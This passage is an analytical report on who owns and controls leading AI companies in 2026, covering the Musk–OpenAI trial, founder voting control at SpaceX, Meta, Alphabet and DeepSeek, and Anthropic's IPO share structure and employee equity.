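Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified a week after Brockman. He confirmed that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). That is roughly 0.8 percent of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation. According to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE, the stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025, or 1 percent of the company at the time.

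The two figures are consistent with Sutskever keeping all his shares through the 2026 funding round, but both are rounded, so he could have sold a few in between.

Brockman's stake was more than four times as large as Sutskever's, although the draft ownership table of 2017 had given them equal shares. Sutskever may have sold stock or lost unvested units when he left, and Brockman may have received further awards. Together they owned about 4.3 percent of OpenAI. If the $80 billion of vested equity held by current and former staff included their holdings, and all of Brockman's stake had vested, the two men owned nearly a third of it. Dividing the staff's 16 percent equally among thousands of employees would therefore greatly overstate what most of them have.

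### Altman's missing shares

Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI. In testimony on 12 May, reported by Bloomberg, he confirmed that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. The value of this interest is unclear. OpenAI pays him a salary of about $76,000, which is small for the head of a large company.

Giving Altman shares has been discussed before. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported talks about giving him 7 percent of the company, according to *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous website. The stake would then have been worth about $10.5 billion. The board replied that "no specific figures have been discussed", and Altman received no shares in the restructuring a year later.

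At a valuation of $852 billion, a 7 percent stake would be worth about $60 billion, twice as much as Brockman's. If OpenAI created new shares for this purpose, every other owner's percentage would shrink by 7 percent, so a Foundation stake of 22 percent would drop to about 20.5 percent.

No later proposal seems to have become public. The ownership table that circulated online in April 2026 listed Altman's stake as "None/Pending", but "Pending" was probably its compiler's guess, not evidence of a planned grant. The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026) reports that the table was labelled "estimated/reconstructed" and "not an official disclosure".

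Supporters of a share grant could argue that it would tie Altman's wealth to OpenAI instead of to companies that sell to it. But it would also give him a much stronger personal reason to favour profit when that conflicts with the charity's mission. Without a grant, he gains little directly when OpenAI's share price rises, but he can still gain from his investments in suppliers and from the influence of his job.

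### The enrichment claim and the verdict

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of using his $38 million in donations to build a charity and then turning it into a business that made them rich. He asked the court to remove both men from their posts and to undo the restructuring. He also sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, which would have gone to the nonprofit.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made Brockman's stake central to this argument. He asked whether holding it breached Brockman's duty to humanity, and why Brockman had not given most of the money to the Foundation. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo questioned him about a line in his 2017 journal asking what would take him to $1 billion, which is about what he would have had left after giving away $29 billion.

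Brockman denied any breach and said that OpenAI had "created the most well-resourced nonprofit in history". Altman argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted both profit and control for himself, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers described the lawsuit as an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's company, xAI. After settlement talks failed, Musk had warned Brockman in a text that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The lawyers tried to introduce the text as evidence, but the judge did not admit it.

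The testimony shows that Brockman became extremely rich from work he began at a charity. The claim fits Altman less well because he has no direct stake, though Musk could point to his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Brockman's defence is incomplete because the nonprofit's wealth shows that the charity gained from the business, but not that $30 billion was a reasonable reward for one person's work. By October 2026, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held a stake worth about $14 billion, roughly half as much as Brockman's, in a company that had issued shares from the start. The departures of 2018 showed that OpenAI needed to offer equity to keep good staff, but it is much less certain that it needed to offer a co-founder this much.

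On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury took about two hours. It applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits of the complaint, according to Fortune (2026), so the court never decided whether the enrichment was wrongful. The finding covered both claims before the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

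The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) quoted her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Gulf News reported that Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

OpenAI's leaders therefore kept their jobs and their shares, and the restructuring stood. But the verdict does not show that a court considered their stakes fair. The evidence that Musk sued too late was that he had known for years about OpenAI's move towards profit, which has little bearing on how much anyone should have earned from it.

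### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

On 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC draft papers for a share listing. It said it expected the news to leak, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). US rules let a company keep such a draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

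OpenAI does not appear to have published the prospectus by early December 2026. The New York Times reported in June that the company was considering a delay because technology shares were volatile. CTech suggests the August share purchase may be another sign that OpenAI is in no hurry to go public, because the purchase gave staff cash without a listing.

A public prospectus would show Altman's holding, even if that is zero, and Brockman's if he is a director or one of the best-paid executives. It would probably omit Sutskever's, since he has left the company and owns far less than 5 percent. Outsiders would still have to estimate how much of the 47 percent belongs to staff.

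## Companies controlled by their founders: SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Chinese labs, 2026

OpenAI's draft prospectus was still private in December 2026, but SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had published one six months earlier. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June. OpenAI's other founders broke off talks with Musk in 2017 because they feared he would gain absolute control, and he has close to that at SpaceX.

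Founders also control Meta, Alphabet and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab. None of the four companies has a nonprofit among its large owners.

### Musk's stake in SpaceX

SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk holds nearly all the Class B stock. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus dated 3 June, attributes 849 million Class A and 5.57 billion Class B shares to him. These include 1.3 billion restricted shares that he has not yet earned and 350 million shares that he could buy by exercising options.

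The percentages below come from the share counts in the prospectus and include the 555,555,555 new shares that SpaceX sold at $135 each. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (SpaceX, 2026) confirms the number of shares and the price.

| Shares counted as Musk's | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Only those he has earned | 40.4% | 79.3% |
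| Also the restricted shares | 46.4% | 83.5% |
| Also the options | 47.8% | 84.4% |

The first row best measures Musk's economic stake, which was worth about $643 billion at the listing price. The second row best measures his voting power, because SpaceX lets him vote the restricted shares before he earns them.

Other published figures for Musk's holding differ mainly because they count different shares. The prospectus gives him 85.1 percent of the votes before the sale of new stock and 84.4 percent after it, including the options in both cases. Its cover gives 82.4 percent, which leaves out the options and uses a larger total of Class B shares. A letter criticising the share structure, which Fortune (2026) described in May, put him at 79 percent of the votes and 42 percent of the equity. Leaving out the restricted shares gives almost the same figures as the letter.

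Musk's restricted shares come in two awards. The larger, of 1 billion shares, vests in 15 steps as SpaceX's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but only if the company has established a permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants. The smaller, of 302 million shares, depends on a rising market value and on enormous data centres beyond Earth. The two awards already give Musk about a fifth of all the votes, though he may never earn any of the shares.

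Musk doesn't need the votes from his restricted shares today, but they would matter if he sold his other stock. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. If Musk sold every share he owns outright and kept only the restricted ones, he would still cast about 46 percent of all votes and hold 77 percent of the remaining Class B stock. Class B holders elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Removing Musk as chief executive or chairman also requires a majority of the Class B votes. According to the letter that Fortune described, "as a mathematical matter" he can be dismissed only if he votes against himself.

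### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

SpaceX paid for xAI in stock, so xAI's investors and staff became SpaceX shareholders. In a stock deal, the companies agree on a value for each side's shares, and the ratio of the two values determines how many new shares a holder receives for each old one.

Suppose, with invented prices, that an xAI share was worth $25 and a SpaceX share $100. Each xAI share would become a quarter of a SpaceX share. An employee with 10,000 unvested xAI stock units, worth $250,000, would receive 2,500 SpaceX units with the same total value, which would normally vest on the original dates. In May 2026 SpaceX split each of its shares into five, which would turn the 2,500 units into 12,500 without changing their total value.

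Some holders went through two such exchanges. xAI bought the parent company of X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, so an investor in X could have received xAI stock that spring and SpaceX stock ten months later.

Musk was on both sides of the February deal, and the prospectus treats SpaceX and xAI as companies "under common control". If the agreed price for xAI was too high, anyone who owned only SpaceX stock lost money. Musk would have gained if he owned a larger percentage of xAI than of SpaceX, and lost if he owned a smaller one.

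According to the prospectus, xAI agreed in November 2025 to give Musk shares each time its value passed one of 12 milestones. SpaceX took over the award, adjusted it and gave him 25 million Class A shares for the first milestone, which xAI had already reached. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the award, including those 25 million shares, and gave him the 302 million restricted Class B shares instead. Musk gave up stock that would have been worth $3.4 billion at the listing price and accepted the extra condition about data centres in space. In return, he immediately received 3 billion votes.

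Staff received much less voting power. SpaceX used to pay its employees in non-voting Class C stock, which became Class A stock, with one vote per share, at the listing. The company's 2024 award plan caps new awards at 366 million shares, or 2.8 percent of all shares after the listing, but this cap does not measure how much employees own.

### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has a much smaller economic stake than Musk but can still outvote all other shareholders combined. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, he held 60.8 percent of the votes on 1 April 2026. His 342 million Class B shares made up 13.5 percent of all Meta's shares. That count excludes 639,347 shares that he votes but that belong to CZ Biohub, a research nonprofit.

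BlackRock, a large fund manager, held about 6.2 percent of Meta's shares according to its most recent filing, from 2024. That is nearly half the size of Zuckerberg's stake, but it gave BlackRock only 2.8 percent of the votes. Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his shares and keep a majority of the votes, if the shares he sold lost their extra votes.

Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Page held 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin 25.3 percent on 6 April 2026, a total of 52.7 percent. Neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders can matter if the two disagree. The founders do not run the company day to day, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held only about 228,000 voting shares.

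Page and Brin's stakes are harder to work out because the ownership table leaves out Alphabet's non-voting Class C stock. Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists 5.4 billion Class C shares, about 45 percent of all the company's shares. Brin held roughly 360 million of them in February 2026, according to Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026*. Together with his voting stock, these give him an economic stake of about 5.9 percent.

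Page's Class B shares amount to 3.2 percent of Alphabet, not counting any Class C stock he owns. PRI's shareholder proposal *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* implies that the two founders together own no more than about 11 percent. That would put Page's total stake between 3.2 percent and roughly 5 percent.

Alphabet's Class C stock carries no votes, which helps the founders keep control. Brin could sell all his Class C shares, about half of his economic stake, without losing any votes. Alphabet also pays its directors and executives in Google Stock Units that convert into Class C shares, which dilutes the founders' economic stakes but not their voting power.

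### AI researchers inside a much larger business

AI staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hold shares in a larger business and cannot own shares in the AI work alone. Google DeepMind's researchers hold stock in Alphabet, which also owns a search engine, YouTube and a large cloud business. Meta's researchers own part of an advertising business that had $201 billion of revenue in 2025, and xAI's staff now own part of SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company.

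This weakens the link between a research success and a researcher's wealth. Suppose a new model adds $50 billion to the value of the company that built it, and one of the researchers holds $2 million of the company's stock.

| Employer | Company value | Rise in value | Researcher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in late 2023 | $86 billion | 58% | $1.16 million |
| OpenAI in 2026 | $852 billion | 5.9% | $117,000 |
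| Meta in 2026 | $1.8 trillion | 2.8% | $56,000 |

Meta's value comes from a shareholder proposal in its proxy statement. A researcher at Meta gains about half as much as one at OpenAI in 2026. The gap was far wider in 2023, and most of it closed because OpenAI grew. Staff at a small private lab still have much more to gain from a single success.

A large enough award can outweigh this effect. If a researcher held one of Meta's $100 million packages from 2025 entirely in stock, a 2.8 percent rise would be worth $2.8 million, far more than an OpenAI employee with $2 million of stock would gain.

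Researchers at a large company therefore usually have less financial reason to rush a model out. They also lose less through their shares if the model fails, and news from the rest of the business can easily affect the share price more than their work does. According to one of the shareholder proposals, Meta's market value fell by $214 billion in October 2025 after its spending on AI alarmed investors. That is more than four times the gain in the example. However, a large company has more to lose from a harmful model, because a scandal could drive away advertisers or bring fines on its other products. Researchers who hold their wealth in the parent company's stock would share that loss.

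### Who owns DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou that publishes its models for anyone to download, took no outside investment until 2026. It has not listed its shares, but Chinese companies must register their owners, and the register is public. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) gives the owners after a change on 17 November 2026:

| Registered owner | Share | Whose money it holds |
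|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Mostly that of Liang Wenfeng, the founder |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | His own |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership | 17.27% | 31 investors in the second funding round |
| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership | 7.04% | Investors in the first round |
| National AI industry investment fund | 0.39% | The Chinese state's |

These are percentages of registered capital, a nominal sum that bears little relation to what investors paid. The second round raised a reported 105.5 billion yuan, about $16 billion, but added only 3.5 million yuan to the registered capital.

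The percentages fit the reported price. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, put in about 10 billion yuan for 9.57 percent of the Chengyan partnership, which comes to 1.65 percent of DeepSeek. That price values the whole company at about 606 billion yuan (roughly $90 billion), close to the 615.5 billion yuan reported by 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*.

Tencent had also invested about 10 billion yuan in the first round, when DeepSeek was worth more than 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). After dilution, Tencent's two investments give it an economic stake of about 4 percent, which is large for an outside investor in DeepSeek.

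Liang owns far more of DeepSeek, about 67.42 percent directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). In April, before any outsider had invested, he held 84.3 percent, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*. The two funding rounds alone would have diluted that to about 63.5 percent. The gap between 63.5 and 67.42 percent may be his share of the first-round partnership, since he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into that round. His stake is therefore probably between 63 and 68 percent.

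According to the April figures, other people owned nearly a quarter of Ningbo Cheng'en, which would be about 12 percent of DeepSeek today. Some of them may be employees, but the register doesn't separate staff from other partners.

### How Liang keeps the votes

Outside investors own part of DeepSeek indirectly, through two limited partnerships. As with OpenAI LP in 2019, the general partner makes the decisions. The general partner of both is Hangzhou Chengce, a small company that is 99 percent owned by Liang. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that Chengce owns only 0.0001 percent of the second-round partnership, but Chengce controls all of that partnership's votes.

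Liang's own shares and the two investor partnerships come to 49.9 percent of DeepSeek. If he also controls Ningbo Cheng'en, as his position as DeepSeek's "actual controller" suggests, he can cast 99.6 percent of the votes. The state's AI fund has the rest. It invested directly in the first round and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder. State-backed investors reportedly supplied 27 percent of the second round's money, but they invested nearly all of it through the partnership, without votes. The state's share of the votes is a poor measure of its influence, because a government can put pressure on a company it regulates without owning shares.

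Investors also had little say over the terms. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that DeepSeek vetted them, gave them little information and refused almost every request to negotiate. At least one state-owned investor stayed out because it would not invest through the partnership. First-round investors accepted a five-year ban on selling. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027, so they may be unable to sell for about four years after the listing.

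The second round also showed how much a company like this depends on one person. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek told prospective investors in July 2026 that it was suspending the deal, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition between the United States and China went viral. The timing doesn't prove that the remarks caused the pause. The delay didn't stop the round from eventually raising about twice its first target of 50 billion yuan.

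### Quick decisions and weak checks

Founders who hold most of the votes can decide quickly and stick to a plan that investors dislike. Meta's board defends its share structure by saying that it lets the company "focus on the long term". The board also says that every director except Zuckerberg is independent and that various studies have found no harm to performance from such structures.

DeepSeek is a better example of what a founder can do with this freedom. Before the first funding round, Liang told investors that he would put AGI research ahead of short-term profit and keep releasing open models. They invested anyway, and they have no votes to overrule him. OpenAI had less freedom in 2025, when it risked losing $20 billion from SoftBank unless it restructured in time.

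The same freedom could help with safety. If Zuckerberg or Liang decided that a model was too dangerous to release, no group of investors could outvote him, however much money the delay cost. But a founder could also release a model that everyone else thought was dangerous. The result depends on one person's judgement, which outsiders can't rely on to stay the same for decades. Class B holders at SpaceX can elect most of the board for as long as any Class B shares exist.

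Critics object mainly that founders risk other people's money, and this objection is much stronger at some of these companies than at others. If a bad decision destroyed $1 billion of value, Liang would lose roughly $670 million, Musk about $400 million, Zuckerberg $135 million, and Page and Brin at most about $110 million between them. Liang therefore has a strong financial reason to avoid mistakes, while other shareholders would bear about 86% of the losses from Zuckerberg's. These figures exclude harm to people who own no shares, and a bigger stake can also tempt a founder to accept more of that harm for profit.

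Outside shareholders have tried to change Meta's voting structure. A pension plan run by NorthStar Asset Management proposed giving every share one vote, phased in over about seven years, and said 88 percent of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025. Even if every outsider voted, 88 percent support would be only about 34 percent of all votes, so Zuckerberg can defeat the proposal on his own. The treasurer of Illinois and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish its voting results separately for each class of shares, which would show such splits. The board opposed that too, calling it unnecessary.

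SpaceX's dealings with one of its directors show how weaker checks can affect ordinary business. The director, Antonio Gracias, founded Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI. The three leases are worth about $20 billion in total, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's funds also own 503 million SpaceX shares, so Gracias has reasons to want SpaceX to do well. He was also due to join the committee that sets executives' pay. Nasdaq normally requires all members of such a committee to be independent directors, but it exempts companies that one shareholder controls, and SpaceX planned to use the exemption. The leases may be fair, but outside shareholders have few ways to challenge them.

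A founder who controls most of a company's votes still faces some checks. Meta's directors agreed to a $190 million settlement in November 2025 after shareholders sued over the company's handling of private data. Regulators can impose fines, and researchers can leave for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. But courts and regulators usually act after the damage is done, and a threat to resign works only when many people make it together.

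### The founders' holdings compared

The economic stakes for Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX are calculated from the companies' share counts. DeepSeek's is a press estimate based on the Chinese register.

| Founder and company | Economic stake | Votes | Staff holding disclosed | Nonprofit holding disclosed | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 40.4% | 83.5% | No total; award plan of up to 2.8% | None | June 2026, SpaceX |
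| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 13.5% | 60.8% | No total | 0.03%, CZ Biohub | 1 April 2026, Meta |
| Larry Page, Alphabet | 3.2% to about 5% | 27.4% | No total | Under 0.01%, two directors' and executives' foundations | 6 April 2026, Alphabet |
| Sergey Brin, Alphabet | 5.9% | 25.3% | As above | As above | February to April 2026, Alphabet |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | About 67% | Up to 99.6% | No total | None | November 2026, IT之家 |

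## Who owns Anthropic: the prospectus of October and November 2026

Anthropic's co-founders each own a much smaller share of their company than Musk, Zuckerberg or Liang own of theirs. Before the company published its prospectus, outsiders knew the size of these stakes only roughly. In August 2026 a person close to Anthropic told Weinberg and Pau that Dario Amodei owned about 2 percent, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. Amodei had already said that the seven co-founders held roughly equal shares, so together they seemed to own about 14 percent.

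Among the largest outside investors, Google held roughly 14 percent of Anthropic, according to court documents, and Amazon held a share in the mid-to-high teens, according to press estimates. Fortune (2026) also reported that Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, but gave no percentage for either. None of these reports gave the total share held by staff.

The prospectus filled some of these gaps in stages. The version of 26 October listed the founders' holdings but left the price blank. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) did the same a week later. The next version, on 10 November, gave an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The final price was $83. Anthropic (2026) announced that trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November and that the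 offering closed the next day.

### The co-founders' shares

The prospectus gives the founders' holdings as of 30 September 2026, and Lichtenberg reproduces them. The percentages below use a fully diluted total of 16.9 billion shares, which the next part explains.

| Co-founder | Role | Shares | Fully diluted percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 million | 1.44% |
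| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 million | 1.43% |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 million | 1.43% |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 million | 1.43% |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 million | 1.43% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 million | 1.42% |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 million | 1.37% |
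| All seven | | 1.69 billion | 9.95% |

The equal split of 2021 has barely changed. McCandlish has about 5 percent fewer shares than Brown, and the others are within 2 percent of each other.

Each count includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units (RSUs) that the founder could turn into shares within 60 days. Together they make up only about 1.2 percent of a typical founder's total, so nearly everything in the table is stock the founders already have. Lichtenberg notes that the ownership table doesn't give the options' exercise price, but even if the options cost nothing to exercise, they would add only $181 million to a stake worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

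Trusts hold some of the shares. A trust holds property for named people, often the founder's family, so the founder may control shares whose gains will go to someone else. Daniela Amodei's share count also includes about 264,500 options and restricted stock units that belong to her spouse.

Dario Amodei's count depends on whether it includes shares he has given away. The prospectus lists him with 245 million, but 4.6 million of those are in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity whose donors give up ownership of the money but can recommend where it goes. Amodei still votes these shares, so they belong in a beneficial ownership table, but he can't spend the proceeds on himself. Lichtenberg leaves them out, which puts Amodei sixth of the seven instead of first.

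The prospectus doesn't give Benjamin Mann's stake. He has worked at Anthropic since its founding and, according to the prospectus, "is often referred to as a co-founder". But the prospectus uses the term co-founders only for the other seven, who control their special voting share through a company he doesn't belong to.

Mann could own a very valuable stake without being listed. Anthropic had about 7.73 billion voting shares after the listing, so an employee who isn't a director or a top executive could own nearly 387 million of them, worth $32 billion at the offer price, without reaching the 5 percent threshold. The seven listed founders are also below that threshold, with about 3 percent of the voting shares each, so they are probably listed because of their posts, their joint voting share and their plans to sell stock in the offering. If Mann also had about 240 million shares, the founding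 group would own 11.4 percent of the company instead of 10 percent, but there is no public evidence that he received as much as the others.

### From share counts to percentages

Anthropic's October filing gave no total share count, but Lichtenberg estimated one. The company had put 846.8 million shares into a new charitable fund and stated that this was 5 percent of its fully diluted shares on 30 June, assuming all of Amazon's convertible notes became shares. Dividing 846.8 million by 0.05 gives about 16.9 billion shares. Amodei's 240.6 million shares are 1.42 percent of that, and the seven founders' 1.69 billion are just under 10 percent.

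The last private funding round provides a rough check on the share count. In May and June 2026, investors paid $589.01 for each preferred share. Anthropic later split each common share into ten, so the equivalent price is $58.90. The round valued the company at $965 billion, which implies about 16.4 billion shares, 3 percent fewer than the other method gives.

The listing then added new shares. Anthropic sold 1.10 billion to the public and another 313 million privately to seven companies, which reduced everyone else's percentage. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes the new total of shares outstanding, about 13.4 billion, from the final prospectus. Other estimates count promised shares too:

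| Count | Total shares | Amodei's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Fully diluted, 30 June, from the charitable fund | 16.9 billion | 1.42% |
| Fully diluted, spring 2026, from the $965 billion valuation | 16.4 billion | 1.47% |
| The June count plus the new shares sold in November | 18.4 billion | 1.31% |
| Shares outstanding after the listing, plus staff options and RSUs | 16.2 billion | 1.48% |

The last two rows both describe Anthropic in the same month but differ by about 2 billion shares. Anthropic may have included shares reserved for future staff awards in its June count, or some convertible notes may not have become shares yet. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Anthropic would be worth about $1.4 trillion fully diluted at $78 a share. That implies about 17.9 billion shares, which gives some support to the larger total.

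This disagreement also explains why press valuations differed so much before the listing. Counting only the 13.09 billion shares due to be outstanding at that stage, Anthropic was worth $1.02 trillion at $78 a share. Bot Mutiny added the options and RSUs and got $1.24 trillion.

The August report that Amodei owned roughly 2 percent was probably also correct. Without the shares sold in November, about 11.95 billion would have been outstanding after the listing. Amodei held 237.8 million of these, or 1.99 percent, excluding his options and RSUs. The person who spoke to Weinberg and Pau was probably counting shares outstanding, while Lichtenberg's 1.4 percent is a share of the fully diluted total.

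### What a founder's stake is worth

Anthropic's share price changed a lot in the first two weeks of trading. The table assumes that the founders kept all the shares listed in October.

| Price | Per share | Amodei's stake | All seven stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last private round, May to June | $58.90 | $14.2 billion | $99 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $20.0 billion | $140 billion |
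| First day's close, 19 November | just over $97 | $23.3 billion | $164 billion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $17.8 billion | $124 billion |
| Close on 30 November | $106.45 | $25.6 billion | $179 billion |
| Latest reported close, about 3 December | $119.68 | $28.8 billion | $202 billion |

The first-day price comes from *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and the next two come from *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026). The latest, $119.68, comes from *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026). It may be the previous day's closing price, because EconoTimes published the article on 3 December before the New York market closed.

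In October Lichtenberg estimated that each founder would have $27 billion to $29 billion if Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion. The early December price put each founder's stake in that range, close to the $30 billion that Brockman reported at OpenAI in May, although Brockman's percentage was more than twice as large.

The $58.90 figure is the least reliable guide to what the founders' shares were worth at the time, because investors paid it for preferred stock. The later prices don't have this problem, but a founder couldn't sell 240 million shares in a few days without pushing the price down.

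Because the founders own a small percentage of Anthropic, they have less incentive to avoid bad decisions. If one destroyed $1 billion of the company's value, each founder would lose about $14 million and the seven together about $100 million. Other owners would bear 90 percent of the loss, slightly more than at Meta. But the founders' stakes are worth so much that none of them can easily ignore the share price. A 10 percent fall from the December price would cost each of them about $2.9 billion, or $0.6 billion of what they would keep after giving away the 80 percent they have pledged.

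### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than the seven founders combined. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, quotes the final prospectus, which said Amazon would own 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent of the outstanding stock after the public offering and the private sale. Those percentages exclude 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks running the public offering, had an option to buy. The banks bought all of them, which reduced the stakes to about 14.4 and 13.3 percent.

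Applying these percentages to the share counts gives the following division of the shares outstanding after the listing:

| Holder | Shares | Percentage of shares outstanding | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.93 billion | 14.4% | $160 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.3% | $147 billion |
| Seven co-founders, without options and RSUs | 1.67 billion | 12.5% | $138 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | 8.4% | $94 billion |
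| Six other companies, shares bought in the private sale | 0.19 billion | 1.4% | $16 billion |
| Everyone else | 6.68 billion | 50.0% | $555 billion |

Amazon's 14.6 percent and a founder's 1.4 percent are based on different share counts. Measured the same way as Amazon's stake, each founder owns about 1.8 percent. If staff turned all their options and RSUs into shares, Amazon's stake would drop to about 11.9 percent and Google's to about 10.9 percent.

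The earlier estimates were fairly accurate. Without the shares sold in November, Amazon would have held about 16 percent, in the middle of the range analysts had guessed. Google bought roughly 120 million of its shares in the private sale. Without those and the other new shares, it would have held 13.8 percent, close to the 14 percent in the court documents.

Amazon bought nothing in the private sale. Its stake comes from earlier investments, including notes that became shares at the listing. Google paid about $10 billion, which counted towards financing it had already promised and reduced the amount Anthropic could still draw from it, on certain conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD, a chip maker, paid $2.5 billion in the sale as part of a $5 billion commitment to buy Anthropic stock. It may have to buy up to $2.5 billion more as its chips reach agreed delivery milestones, and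 that would dilute the other owners slightly.

The other private buyers were Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner points out that five of the seven buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Owning Anthropic stock gives a supplier only a weak reason to keep its prices low. If Google overcharged Anthropic by $1 billion, it would lose about $133 million through its shares and still gain $867 million overall. A supplier with a 1 percent stake would lose only $10 million. No public evidence shows that any of them has overcharged.

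Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for sales. Customers can buy Claude through their cloud accounts with the three companies, and these purchases brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Dina. In its filing, Anthropic described the companies as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Their shares carry no vote on general matters, so they could put pressure on Anthropic only through these contracts.

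### Estimating the staff's holding

Holders in the "everyone else" row own half of Anthropic's outstanding shares. They include venture funds, current and former staff, earlier corporate investors and probably the charitable fund. The investment firm Coatue is one of the few with a reported holding. Dina puts its stake at about $10.5 billion at the expected valuation, or roughly 1 percent of the company.

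The prospectus doesn't list the staff's shares separately, because vested shares are the same Class A stock that a venture fund owns. Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees, but it has no claim on the company's value, so it doesn't help measure the staff's economic stake.

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) described the $232 billion figure that circulated for employee equity at the listing as a windfall for roughly 5,300 employees. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the calculation. The final prospectus lists options on 1.774 billion shares and 1.027 billion RSUs. Multiplying the total by the IPO price of $83 gives $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million per employee.

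This overstates what staff had earned. The RSUs, worth $85 billion at the offer price, had not met their service condition when the shares began trading, so more than a third of the "windfall" was pay that employees would lose if they left. Staff would also have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, about $5.2 billion in all. Some of the options presumably belong to former employees, who aren't among the 5,300.

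But $232.5 billion leaves out the shares that staff already own, which could be worth far more than these deductions. It also excludes 47 million RSUs that Anthropic granted after September.

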